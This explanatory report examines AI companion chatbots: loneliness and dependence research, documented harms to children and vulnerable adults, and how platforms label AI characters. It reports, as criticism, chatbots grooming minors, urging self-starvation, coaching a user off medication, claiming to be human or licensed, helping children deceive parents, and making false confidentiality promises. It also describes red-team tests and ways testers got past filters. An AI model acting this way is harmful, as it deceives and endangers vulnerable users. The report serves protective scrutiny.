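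The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Since 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity and a fifth had never used it socially, most were not companion users. So AI may reduce human contact without anyone becoming attached to it, because people stop needing to ask each other things.

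The result warrants caution because participants knew which group they were in, and those who had gone two weeks without AI may have expected to feel more sociable. A quarter of the one-day group also dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although the estimates were similar after the researchers corrected for dropout. General mood and well-being did not measurably improve, which matches earlier studies of similar length that the researchers cite.

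*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of companion users, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and followed up about a year later, when 439 replied. People who used the service intensively at the start tended to be using it intensively at the follow-up too. They were also more likely by then to treat it as a companion (a standardised coefficient of 0.32, where 0 means no relationship) and to tell it personal things (0.28). Heavier engagement at the follow-up was associated with less time spent with people in person, which was itself associated with lower well-being.

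The researchers interpret this as displacement, with chatbots taking the place of human company. That may be right, but they measured in-person contact only at the follow-up, at the same time as current chatbot use and well-being. People who lost touch with friends during the year and then turned to Character.AI would produce the same figures. Chatbot use at the start also had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for initial well-being and later use. One would expect such a link if companions steadily harmed most of their users. Dropout was also heavy, with intensive users and people with higher well-being less likely to return for the second survey, and statistical corrections can only partly make up for that.

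Another longitudinal study, Folk and Dunn's *How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?* (2026), examined whether companion use predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts companion use. Zhang and colleagues count it among the studies that associate companion use with greater loneliness. But Zhao and colleagues point out that such observational studies can't separate the effects of AI from pre-existing differences.

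For adults, the brief relief from loneliness is well supported. The evidence that AI use makes people lonelier over weeks is weaker, and the one randomised trial that supports it found a small effect and mostly involved ordinary use of ChatGPT. Lonely people are also quite likely to turn to companions more, which would explain much of Gallup's pattern even if the products did no harm. A minority could still be seriously harmed, since an average effect near zero can include some people who benefit and others who get much worse.

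### How researchers measure dependence

Fang and colleagues used one questionnaire to measure emotional dependence, which they defined as distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. A second measured problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that damages someone's health or social life. They tracked loneliness and time with other people separately, which is sensible because a person can feel lonely around others, or be content with a chatbot after they have stopped seeing anyone.

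Hours of use don't measure loneliness or dependence. One teenager may spend two hours a night writing an adventure with a role-play chatbot, enjoy it, and close the app when a friend calls. Another may talk to a character for only 15 minutes a night but be unable to sleep without it. Only the second teenager shows signs of dependence. Fang and colleagues make a similar point about video games, where one study found that intensely involved players did better than lonely people who played casually.

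Their own results also give a reason not to use time as a stand-in. Longer daily use was associated with higher dependence scores, but the link was stronger among people whom the researchers had assigned impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, so dependence apparently doesn't require long emotional conversations. Perhaps these people came to rely on ChatGPT for thinking rather than comfort, which a questionnaire about "needing" the chatbot could also detect.

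Most participants in that trial were far from dependent. After the first week, their dependence scores averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. They chatted for about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Some of the teenagers on Reddit described chatting for hours every night, so the trial's results should not be extrapolated to them.

Another test of dependence is whether people can stop. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that in Guingrich and Graziano's trial, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika in the four weeks after the study ended. The participants had not sought out a companion, so this result applies more to casual users than to committed ones. About a quarter of the Character.AI users who answered Zhang and colleagues' second survey had stopped using the service. Intensive users were more likely to have stayed,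 but people who used it mainly for companionship were no more likely to have stayed than those who used it mainly for something else. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that companionship alone doesn't keep people using the service.

In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 81% of those who finished the two weeks had avoided AI throughout, in return for an $80 bonus. But the researchers recruited only people willing to accept payment for stopping, which presumably excluded anyone who couldn't face an evening without an AI character.

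A full measure of emotional dependence would need to cover every part of it, including what the user has given up for the character. Researchers would also need to repeat the measure over time to distinguish one bad month before exams from a habit that lasts two years.

### Which users are most at risk

The evidence is strongest for people who are already isolated or distressed, but even there it is mostly correlational. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who tended to form strong attachments or avoided their own emotions ended the month lonelier than others. People who had used companion apps before ended it more dependent on ChatGPT. Among people who had little social contact to begin with, having personal conversations was associated with a small further drop in socialising. Unlike the other findings, this one draws on the trial's random assignment of conversation topics.

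SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) summarises a paper by Yutong Zhang's team, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* that August, which found that the companion users who disclosed most had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. Confiding in a chatbot may do harm, but the finding is equally consistent with unhappy people having more to confide and nobody else to tell. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) interprets earlier research as showing that heavy, emotionally dependent use can push out human contact, particularly for people without much support, but that isolated people can also gain the most from having something that responds. *I am here for you* (2025), which compared chatbots' styles of speaking, found that vulnerable adolescents may also be drawn to the warmest ones.

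The effect of age is harder to judge, though there are good reasons to think a 12-year-old is at greater risk than an adult. Younger children more readily believe that a machine has a mind. Guingrich and Graziano cite a study of 18 families in which children thought of a Google Home speaker as one of the family more than the adults did, and those aged 5 to 7 became emotionally attached to it. Adolescents are also still learning how to argue and make up with friends, which a character that always gives way can't teach them. Researchers have measured the belief in a mind and the attachment, but it is only plausible, not established, that these lead to lasting loneliness.

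The adult trials can't fill this gap, because results from people with an average age of 40 are very weak evidence about secondary school pupils. In Fang and colleagues' study, older participants were slightly more likely to become dependent, but that doesn't show that 13-year-olds are safe.

Classroom studies provide some direct evidence that AI can displace children's contact with other people. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) describes studies in which students who worked with AI "peers" reported weaker social cohesion. In others, children asked the AI questions they used to ask classmates, and quiet students asked their teachers even fewer questions than before. Zhao and colleagues saw the reverse in adults, some of whom turned to relatives for recipes once they had no AI to ask. The classroom studies don't provide evidence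 about attachment, because none of the children had an AI friend.

The concern about autistic teenagers is based mostly on reasoning about what the products offer. A companion is predictable, can stay on one subject indefinitely and never mocks a clumsy remark. A teenager who finds classmates confusing could use it to rehearse a conversation before having it, or could find it so much easier than classmates that the real conversation never happens. Both probably occur, since autistic teenagers differ from one another as much as other teenagers do. The trials above were not designed to compare autistic users with others, so they give no estimate of how often either occurs.

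For people prone to delusions, the worry is that a chatbot will agree with them. A friend who hears that the neighbours are sending coded messages will usually look doubtful, whereas a sycophantic chatbot may ask what the messages say. Fang and colleagues cite research showing that chatbots tend to echo what users believe even when it is false, but this does not establish how often they turn a passing suspicion into a fixed belief. Guingrich and Graziano describe a man whose Replika encouraged his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth. He had the idea before he met the chatbot, and they leave open whether he would have acted without it, so the case shows that a chatbot can go along with a dangerous plan but not how much difference it made.

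People with cognitive impairment may not understand or remember that the character is an AI, a problem the other groups mostly don't face. Someone with dementia could read a label in the morning and believe by the afternoon that a real woman is waiting for a reply, so a notice shown once would be useless. Companionship might still do such a person good. Guingrich and Graziano note that therapy dolls have helped some elderly people. A doll's owner may not always be clear about what it is either, but a doll, unlike a chatbot, can't ask for money or suggest a meeting. These risks are reasons for care, and the loneliness trials did not measure them.

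### What nobody has tested for long enough

Saha and colleagues' October 2026 review shows that little is known about whether safeguards for minors work. They collected 100 empirical studies on under-18s and AI, listed the risks and countermeasures in each, and recorded whether each countermeasure had only been proposed, had been built, or had been evaluated. For most risks, countermeasures had only been proposed. Few countermeasures had been built, and fewer still had been evaluated.

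The evaluations often measured technical performance, such as how accurately a filter spots a dangerous message, rather than whether children came to less harm. One test that the review cites ran safety filters on conversations between young people and AI, and the best filter missed about a third of the risky exchanges. A test like this takes each conversation separately, so it can miss dependence that grows through months of individually harmless messages, such as "Good night, I'll be here tomorrow." An operator could fix every error the test revealed and still not know whether its teenage users had stopped seeing their friends.

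The review draws on a narrower range of research than its title suggests. Saha and colleagues searched computing conferences and journals, so a clinical trial in a psychiatric journal would not appear, and 71 of the 100 papers come from a single conference on human–computer interaction. They also included every kind of AI that children meet, from school software to welfare systems, so their count doesn't show how many safeguards for companion chatbots remain untested.

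There is also little evidence on long-term use. The randomised trials described here lasted between 15 minutes and four weeks, and the one study that followed companion users for a year surveyed them twice and included no one under 18. A child who starts using a companion at 13 could talk to the same character for five years before being old enough for Zhang and colleagues' study.

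## What harms to young and vulnerable users have been documented?

Some harms are easier to observe than loneliness because they happen in the chat itself, where people can save the replies. Researchers pose as children and record what characters write to them. Users complain in app reviews, journalists obtain internal company documents, and families and state governments quote conversations in lawsuits. This evidence shows what chatbots can do, but it is a poor guide to how often they do it, because testers try to provoke harmful replies and lawyers choose the worst messages.

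### Sexual content and grooming

The most detailed test was of Character.AI. For *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adults working for ParentsTogether Action, an American parents' advocacy group, posed as five children aged 12 to 15, including Emma, an autistic 13-year-old with depression. The researchers picked ten popular characters for each child and chatted with each character for 15 minutes, giving the child's age within the first five. They then held longer conversations with the 26 characters that asked questions and suggested ideas of their own. The researchers logged 669 harmful replies in about 50 hours.

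| Kind of reply | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | A 34-year-old art teacher confesses romantic feelings to a 12-year-old pupil |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Characters claim to feel abandoned while the child is away |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | A pirate suggests faking a kidnapping and sending the girl's parents a ransom note |
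| Mental health risks | 58 | A *Star Wars* heroine explains how to hide from parents that a girl has stopped her antidepressants |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | A character helps plan the humiliation of a transgender teenager |

The group's headline rate of one harmful reply every five minutes applies only to conversations like these. The researchers dropped the 24 less inventive characters after the first round, and those they kept included one called "Enticed Stepsister". The testers also sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves or played along with a romance. A child solving a murder with a cartoon detective would presumably see far fewer harmful replies. But real 12-year-olds play along too, and the characters carried on after the testers stated the child's age.

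Character.AI's filter blocked some explicit messages. In one chat it stopped a message to a 12-year-old from Kai, a chatbot character presented as a 21-year-old beach artist. Kai then urged her to move to a "private chat", although the conversation was already private. Human abusers similarly coax children off moderated services. A filter for explicit language can also miss the flattery and promises of secrecy that come earlier, since these contain nothing explicit.

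Common Sense Media had tested several companion apps that April with Stanford University's Brainstorm lab, which works on technology and mental health. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) lists Character.AI, Nomi and Replika among them and concludes that such products pose unacceptable risks to minors. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI reports a serious weakness in voice mode. The app often refused typed prompts from teen accounts, but some testers who switched to speech found no sign of those limits, and one character engaged in sexual behaviour with an account modelled on a 14-year-old after the tester had stated the age explicitly. The assessment also repeats several lawsuit claims as if they were established facts, so its own tests deserve more weight than its list of cases.

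Character.AI was the only app in that assessment that allowed teenage users. According to Egypt Independent, the researchers warned that a teenager could get round the companies' protections by giving a false birthdate.

Evidence from real users is less detailed, but it doesn't depend on adults playing a part. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 Google Play reviews of Replika from 2017 to 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews, kept the 35,105 that software classed as negative, and used a language model to flag complaints of unwanted sexual behaviour. The model flagged 1,040 reviews, and the researchers kept 800 after checking them by hand.

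Of the 800 reviews, 177 described a chatbot that persisted after the user objected, and 106 described unwanted photos or requests for photos. In 93 reviews, users complained that flirting led to an offer of a paid plan. By the seventh message, one user had been asked to view blurred lingerie pictures. Some users received advances even though they had chosen a "brother" or "mentor" setting. Only 21 reviewers identified themselves as minors, and one reviewer wrote that the role-play stayed sexual after they told the chatbot they were a minor.

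The 800 complaints make up about 2% of the negative reviews and 0.5% of all reviews collected. Neither figure measures the share of users whom Replika harassed, because most people never write a review. Complaints peaked at just under 3% of monthly reviews in December 2022, when the company extended erotic selfies to male avatars, and fell after it restricted sexual content early in 2023. This timing suggests that the company's product decisions contributed substantially to the behaviour.

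Survey evidence is less specific. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, which announced Robb and Mann's results, reports that about a third of teenagers who used AI companions had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, which could have been anything from a sexual advance to an odd joke.

In August 2025, Reuters reported on Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages that the company's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved. The standards permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", although they forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Because staff had approved the standards, a faulty filter is not the only possible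 explanation for romantic chatbot conversations with children, but the document does not show how many children had such conversations.

The products have changed since these tests. Character.AI has ended open-ended chat for under-18s, so nobody could now repeat the ParentsTogether test from an account that gives a child's true age. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT that August. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play.

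### Encouragement of self-harm and disordered eating

The most disturbing chatbot messages about self-harm and eating are alleged in a lawsuit. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026 and later disclosed passages that the public complaint had blacked out. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes several of the messages, all from 2025. A chatbot allegedly called a user who was worried about their weight "a whale" and told them to starve themselves for a week or two. Another allegedly encouraged a user who was considering self-harm. In March 2025 someone emailed the company's help centre to say that a chatbot had mocked them as a mentally ill child and urged them to end their life.

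Kentucky says that some of the users were children but doesn't give their ages, and the circumstances of the conversations are unclear. Context could change how an insult reads, since a user may have asked the chatbot to play a cruel villain. It would matter much less for advice about starving, which a user could follow whatever the story was. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour in October 2026 and couldn't, but one reporter's informal attempt is only weak evidence that the company has fixed the problem.

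A test of therapist characters shows that a chatbot can give sensible advice at first and dangerous advice later. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) reports conversations with four therapist characters and one psychiatrist character on Character.AI. One researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who disliked their antidepressant, and exchanged roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character.

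When the user first mentioned stopping the drug, 48 messages in, one therapist character asked about side effects and whether the doctor knew. Fifteen messages later it was praising the user's bravery. By about the 97th message it had supplied a schedule for cutting the dose, and soon afterwards it told the user to forget the professional advice for a moment. The psychiatrist character resisted longer but eventually also helped the user plan to come off the drug. By then, the chat contained so many messages sympathetic to quitting that more were likely.

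The test involved only one tester and five characters, so it can't show how often such conversations go wrong. The tester also kept returning to the same wish, but a depressed person who wants to stop taking medication might well do that too.

Adults have made similar allegations about general-purpose chatbots. Hengesbach and Winters summarise the case of Hannah Madden, 32, one of the plaintiffs in seven lawsuits brought against OpenAI in late 2025. Madden first used ChatGPT for work, and alleges that it later affirmed her suicidal thoughts and encouraged delusions, including the idea that she was not human. She later entered psychiatric care involuntarily.

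### Failure to respond to a crisis

General-purpose chatbots handle a clear statement of distress better than hints scattered through a long chat. A girl might mention skipping lunch on Monday and feeling cold all the time on Wednesday, then ask on Friday how to avoid a family dinner. None of these messages is alarming alone. In tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI published in November 2025, Common Sense Media and the Brainstorm lab found that the chatbots often gave appropriate, scripted replies in brief exchanges but missed clues and became distracted in longer ones (Common Sense Media, 2025).

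OpenAI had acknowledged that August that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. A Meta spokesperson objected to the test, telling Education Week (2025) that the researchers had run it before the company introduced important safety updates for teenagers.

Even apps built for therapy can fail teenagers in a crisis. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) reports on more than 3,100 test exchanges with five such apps. Wysa, one of the most popular, failed to recognise signs of psychiatric emergencies. With two apps used in schools, Alongside and Sonar, a trained person phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes. Both apps back up the AI with human staff, who may deserve more of the credit than the software.

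The October 2026 test of ChatGPT's teen version also covered crises, and the results were much worse than for sexual role-play. OpenAI had promised to notify parents of dangerous chats, but no alerts arrived when the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. Parents who have set up alerts may assume their child is safe because they haven't received one.

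Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, says that OpenAI disputes the findings because the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to the company. Common Sense Media, which did the testing, was not an obvious opponent of OpenAI, since the two had partnered that January on a youth AI safety measure.

A smaller test the same month got mixed results on parental alerts. Brinsa (2026), in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, describes four ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds, each linked to a parent account for at least a day before testing. The British and Irish parent accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parent accounts received no warning for at least five days after testing ended. Alerts may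 work less well on new accounts or in some countries, but four accounts are too few to tell. The researchers also judged 49 of ChatGPT's 120 initial answers harmful.

### False professional credentials

Testers have easily found characters that claim invented qualifications. One of the five characters Hengesbach and Winters tested claimed to be licensed. In the ParentsTogether test, a character called "Autism Therapist" told 13-year-old Emma that it was a real person with years of training, then said its degree was in economics. A dermatologist character also claimed to be human after offering medical advice.

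A model playing a therapist will talk as though it had a therapist's training. Character.AI's policies forbid characters that give medical advice, but Hengesbach and Winters easily found popular characters that do.

A false professional title can make dangerous advice seem more credible. Emma told the chatbot Autism Therapist that she had lied to her parents so she could visit the flat of an adult man she had met online. The chatbot praised the plan and suggested what to wear. A human therapist would have recognised that a child was in danger and, in the United States, might have been legally required to report it.

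According to Fortune (2025), the April assessment found that companions routinely claimed to be real, despite the disclaimers many of these products carry. The tests did not measure how many users believe these claims. An adult may trust the disclaimer over the character, but a 12-year-old or someone with dementia may struggle to work out which to believe.

### Isolation from family and friends

Some characters helped the invented children deceive their parents. An 18-year-old boyfriend character planned with 14-year-old River to send River's parents a fake wedding invitation so that he and River could be alone. Another character convinced a 13-year-old that the only two guests at her birthday party had come to mock her.

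Other exchanges were more ambiguous. Amir, a lonely 14-year-old, told a chatbot playing Gwen Stacy from *Spider-Man* that his parents and school were keeping the two of them apart. It suggested using his free time better or negotiating with his parents. When he proposed sneaking his phone into school, it called this a great idea and explained how to hide the phone. This looks more like sycophancy than an attempt to isolate him, though it could affect a real boy in much the same way.

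*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out a taxonomy of relational risks, with 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as deferring to the AI's judgement, and a separate list of 35 harms, such as distress or lost autonomy. The separation is useful because people can rely on a companion without coming to harm. The researchers applied the taxonomy to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after excluding conversations that were purely role-play. They found at least one overreliance behaviour in 72 conversations (63.2%) and at least one harm in 12 (10.5%).

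The 63.2% figure is less alarming than it sounds. The most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, such as by asking a character about its "life as a spy". Telling the chatbot about one's private life also counted. Direct signs of isolation were rare. Only five conversations contained a statement that the user didn't need to talk to others, and the researchers recorded one case in which the companion displaced human contact. Five conversations contained 61% of the messages that showed overreliance, so the heaviest reliance was concentrated in a few people.

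The harm figure is also hard to interpret. "Dependency" is listed among the harms and "emotional dependence" among the overreliance behaviours, so harm and overreliance will tend to occur together partly by definition. One woman's distress was counted as a harm although it followed reasonable advice from the chatbot, which had encouraged her to see a therapist when she couldn't afford one.

But some harm may not appear in a transcript, such as when someone cancels dinner with friends to keep chatting. Many of these histories also left little time for anyone to become isolated. Among the 63 participants whose records had usable dates, the median history covered about a tenth of a day.

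The researchers also tested whether language models could detect the 14 behaviours, as an operator might want to do. At least one configuration met the researchers' standard on 12 of them. None detected users saying they didn't need other people, the behaviour most relevant to isolation, but there were only five examples to find.

### Exposure of intimate data

All five characters that Hengesbach and Winters tested promised confidentiality. "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," one replied. Character.AI's privacy policy lets the company collect chats and sometimes voice data, and its terms allow it to share user data with third parties. The characters have no control over this, so users can't rely on their promises.

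Character.AI's bankruptcy has made the problem more pressing because users' private conversations could be sold. In October 2026 the Illinois Attorney General joined a coalition of 40 attorneys general in warning that the company holds such conversations with children and adults, including chats about mental health and relationships. They asked for privacy and safety protections in any sale. Brinsa reports a $10 million bid for a package that includes the app and users' chat histories, on condition that the company can transfer the records without asking users again.

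Two of the five therapy apps in Common Sense Media's 2026 test, Earkick and Youper, also disappeared from app stores during the testing period. This left more than 3 million users without support and not knowing what would happen to their mental health data.

These cases show how intimate data could reach strangers, but none is a known leak. Some Replika reviewers were frightened because the chatbot had claimed to watch or record them through their cameras, though Namvarpour and colleagues think these claims were probably hallucinations.

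### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after extensive conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became deeply attached to one of them, saw it as a romantic partner and withdrew from his offline life. According to the family's lawsuit, the chats included sexual content, and the chatbots did not intervene or offer help when he shared suicidal thoughts. In their last exchange, allegedly moments before his death, he suggested that he could come home to the character, and it urged him to. The reply fit the romantic role-play, but someone who knew what he had written earlier might have recognised that he was in danger.

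Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four others, including one over the death of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta, so the families' allegations never went to trial.

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. He had started using ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, for homework. His parents allege that when he began to express suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT responded with empathy and encouraged him to share more. They say it later discouraged him from talking to people close to him, gave him information about methods and offered to help with a suicide note. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both descriptions of the chats could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then continue a dangerous conversation.

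Raine had no obvious reason to think ChatGPT was a person, so his case belongs with the harms that can happen to users who know they are talking to an AI.

### What individual cases can show

Chat logs from cases like these can be strong evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but they can't show how many deaths a product causes or prevents, because among millions of users some would die by suicide whatever the product did.

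Suppose a companion service has 20 million users, roughly the monthly figure Character.AI has reported, and assume for illustration that people like them die by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year. Then 2,000 users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. If one in 20 of them had discussed suicide with a character, their families could find 100 such conversations.

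If the chatbot leads to 50 deaths a year that would not otherwise have happened and prevents 150, the annual total falls from 2,000 to 1,900. If it instead leads to 150 deaths and prevents 50, the total rises to 2,100. Lawyers could find a dozen dreadful transcripts in either case. The people who survived because of a conversation would rarely come to anyone's attention, and might not know themselves that it had saved them.

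The real calculation would be harder, because a service that attracts lonely people will have more users who are already at risk when they start using it. Hengesbach and Winters cite an estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week show signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or other mental health emergencies. The estimate indicates how many vulnerable people use the product, but not how many have a condition that it worsens.

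A single dangerous reply, such as a chatbot telling a child to starve, is reason enough for the operator to fix the chatbot, even if its total effect on users is unknown.

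## How do social platforms label AI characters now?

Most of the labelling rules that social platforms introduced in 2026 cover AI-made pictures, videos and faces, and only a few cover chatbots that answer messages. Instagram, which has gone furthest, changed its policy three times that year and no longer recommends unlabelled profiles that feature an AI-generated person. Chatbot operators mostly design their own notices, so what a user sees depends on the app.

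### What the label describes

A label can apply to a chatbot, an account or a single post. If Corvin the lighthouse keeper had an Instagram profile and software wrote all his replies, a label on the chatbot would show users that no person was answering them.

An account can also have an AI-generated face and a human owner. Imagine Maya, a travel influencer whose owner generates her photos and writes her captions. Someone who messages Maya might get a reply from the owner, a hired assistant or a chatbot, and a label saying that her face is AI-generated would not show which of them had replied. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found half a dozen AI-generated influencers with roughly a million Instagram followers between them. The accounts posted fake photos with celebrities to attract more followers. All but one of the influencers had a profile on Fanvue, a site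 that sells explicit content, and most of the Instagram accounts did not disclose that the women were AI-generated.

A label on a post applies only to that post. A real teenager can share an AI-generated video, so a label on the video doesn't show whether the account belongs to a real person.

An account can belong to a real person even if AI writes its replies. For example, a singer might let a chatbot answer her fans. A label for AI-generated people would not apply to her account because she is real, but a fan who confides in her there could easily become attached in the false belief that she writes the replies herself.

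### Where users see it

| Form | When the user sees it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Profile badge | On the character's page, and sometimes beside its name elsewhere | A user who starts from a message may never open the page |
| Opening notice | At the top of a new chat | New messages push it off the screen |
| Persistent banner | For as long as the chat is open | Users may stop noticing it, and a voice call may not show it |
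| Periodic reminder | After a set time or number of messages | A short chat may end before the first one |
| The character's own answer | When the user asks whether it is human | The character may claim to be human |

Ordinary software displays the badges, notices, banners and reminders, so they can appear whatever the character writes. A language model writes the character's answers, so Dr Corvin may insist he is a real doctor on the same screen as a notice that he is an AI. The therapist character in the ParentsTogether test made a similar claim.

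An operator can require every character to admit to being an AI when asked, but it is hard to tell when the question is sincere. A player in a detective story may ask a suspect whether he is a man or a machine and want an answer that fits the plot, while a lonely 13-year-old may type the same words and want the truth. A model that always breaks character will spoil some stories, but that seems much less serious than misleading the 13-year-old.

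### Meta's own characters

Meta introduced 28 AI characters in September 2023, several of them with celebrities' faces. Their Instagram and Facebook profiles included the line "AI managed by Meta". The company dropped the celebrity characters the following year but left some of the others online.

According to Social Media Today, reports emerged in late 2024 that Meta planned to fill its apps with AI personas that would behave like human-run accounts, replying to people's posts and liking them so that users felt more noticed. Users then came across the surviving AI profiles from 2023, including Liv, whose biography described her as a "proud Black queer momma". After an outcry in January 2025, Meta deleted the profiles, explaining that a bug had prevented people from blocking them. Liv was labelled as an AI, but many people objected anyway because a company had invented a Black mother and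 given her a family. Meta does not appear to have gone ahead with the wider plan.

In 2024 Meta promised to clearly label replies from creators' AI Studio characters. Meta can easily identify these replies because its own systems generate them, but it is harder to ensure that users see and remember the label. In August 2025 Reuters reported the death of a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment, who fell while hurrying to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta character on Facebook Messenger. The character had told him it was real and given him an address. A notice at the top of the chat identified the messages as AI-generated, but the character's first few texts pushed it off the screen.

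### Instagram's rule for AI-generated people

Meta's labels for other people's AI content began with individual posts and later extended to whole accounts.

| Date | Label or change | What it covers | If the label is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "Made with AI", later "AI info" | Posts | Possible penalties where Meta requires a label |
| May 2026 | "AI creator" | Accounts that regularly post AI content | No penalty, because the label is optional |
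| 31 August 2026 | "AI-generated profile" | Accounts that feature an AI-generated person | Instagram stops recommending the account |
| 2 December 2026 | Labels compulsory for realistic images as well as video and audio | Posts | Meta stops recommending the post, and the accounts of repeat offenders |

Instagram's May 2026 label didn't distinguish AI characters from real people who use AI tools. Engadget's *Instagram is testing optional 'AI creator' labels* gives its wording as "This profile posts content that was generated or modified with AI", which could describe a real photographer who edits with AI as well as a woman who doesn't exist. Creators also had little reason to use the label. MediaPost's *Instagram Unveils New 'AI Creator' Account Label* reports that adding or omitting it had no effect on recommendations.

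Instagram renamed the label that August, after users complained about following people who turned out to be synthetic. The label is for profiles where the featured person "was generated or substantially created with AI", according to the company announcement quoted in Net Influencer's *Instagram to Limit the Reach of Unlabeled AI-Generated Profiles*. Human creators who use AI to edit photos or help with captions are exempt.

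When Instagram detects a profile that it thinks should have the label, it notifies the owner. The owner can check the Account Status page to see whether the profile has lost eligibility for recommendations, which include the Explore page and the short videos called Reels. Adding the label or winning an appeal restores eligibility. An owner who adds the label before getting a notice loses no reach. TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026) adds that detection and notices were due to start in the weeks after the announcement.

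The penalty should matter more to Maya's owner, who needs strangers to discover her, than to an account that finds people by messaging them. Net Influencer mentions a WIRED investigation of more than two dozen apparently AI-generated men who promoted a dating app, some reportedly by direct message. An unlabelled profile can also stay online and keep its existing followers.

The label may also be missing from posts, where people most often see the character. Instagram shows it beside a post only if the post has no AI label of its own, as TechRepublic explains. Someone scrolling past a video of Maya might learn that AI made the video, but not that Maya is invented. Many real people also post AI videos, so the viewer would have to open her profile to find out. Users still can't learn from the profile label who, or what, writes Maya's messages.

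The December rule closed a large gap in Meta's labelling rules for posts. Meta's earlier guidance required labels on realistic video and audio but exempted still images, which are the easiest way to depict an invented person's life. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) reports that the new rule added photorealistic images and took effect immediately. Sunnetci's *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (2026) reports that cartoons, other clearly stylised work and minor edits remain exempt. Instagram now also warns creators before they publish a file that contains signs of AI use.

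Facebook adopted the same rule that day. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Facebook also changed its "AI creator" tag to "AI-generated Page". Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the changes well, because it has failed to remove so much realistic AI material, including videos of child abuse.

### Notices on other platforms

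Character.AI puts its notices in the conversation. In December 2024 the company said every chat carried a disclaimer that the character was not a real person and that users should treat its words as fiction. Characters with words such as "therapist" or "doctor" in their names had another warning not to rely on them for professional advice. The company also announced a notification for users who had spent an hour on the service. These notices reach people while they are chatting, which a badge on a profile may not, but the characters can still contradict them.

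Snapchat's built-in chatbot, launched in 2023, has the label in its name, My AI. Users can rename it, but those who do presumably already know it is an AI.

X lets the owner of an automated account add an "Automated" label that names the account that runs it. The company, then called Twitter, began testing the label in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The label describes how an account posts, not what kind of character it presents, so a bot that posts earthquake readings and an AI girlfriend could both have it.

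TikTok's rules are closer to Instagram's rules for posts. Since 2023, TikTok has required creators to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. The music streaming service Spotify also introduced a label for invented people, an "AI Persona" badge, in August 2026.

A teenager who uses several of these apps therefore has to learn what each app's labels mean. "AI info" on a photo may mean that someone generated the photo with AI or only edited it with AI. "Automated" on an account may mean that a simple script runs it, not a language model. The teenager cannot learn from either label whether a person will read a message sent to that account.

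### How a platform knows what to label

Platforms rely first on self-declaration, which costs little and works for people who have nothing to hide. But Maya's owner may expect to lose followers by admitting that she is synthetic. Lindsey Gamble's *Instagram Updates Its AI-Generated Profile Label and Limits Recommendations for Undisclosed Profiles* argues that the threat of limited recommendations gives such accounts more incentive to be open. It does, but how much depends on their chance of being caught.

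Provenance data embedded in a file can identify it as AI-generated even when its owner doesn't disclose this. Many technology companies support a standard for such data from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). An image generator that follows the standard attaches a record of how it made the file, with a digital signature that reveals later tampering. When someone uploads the file, the platform reads the record and can display a label.

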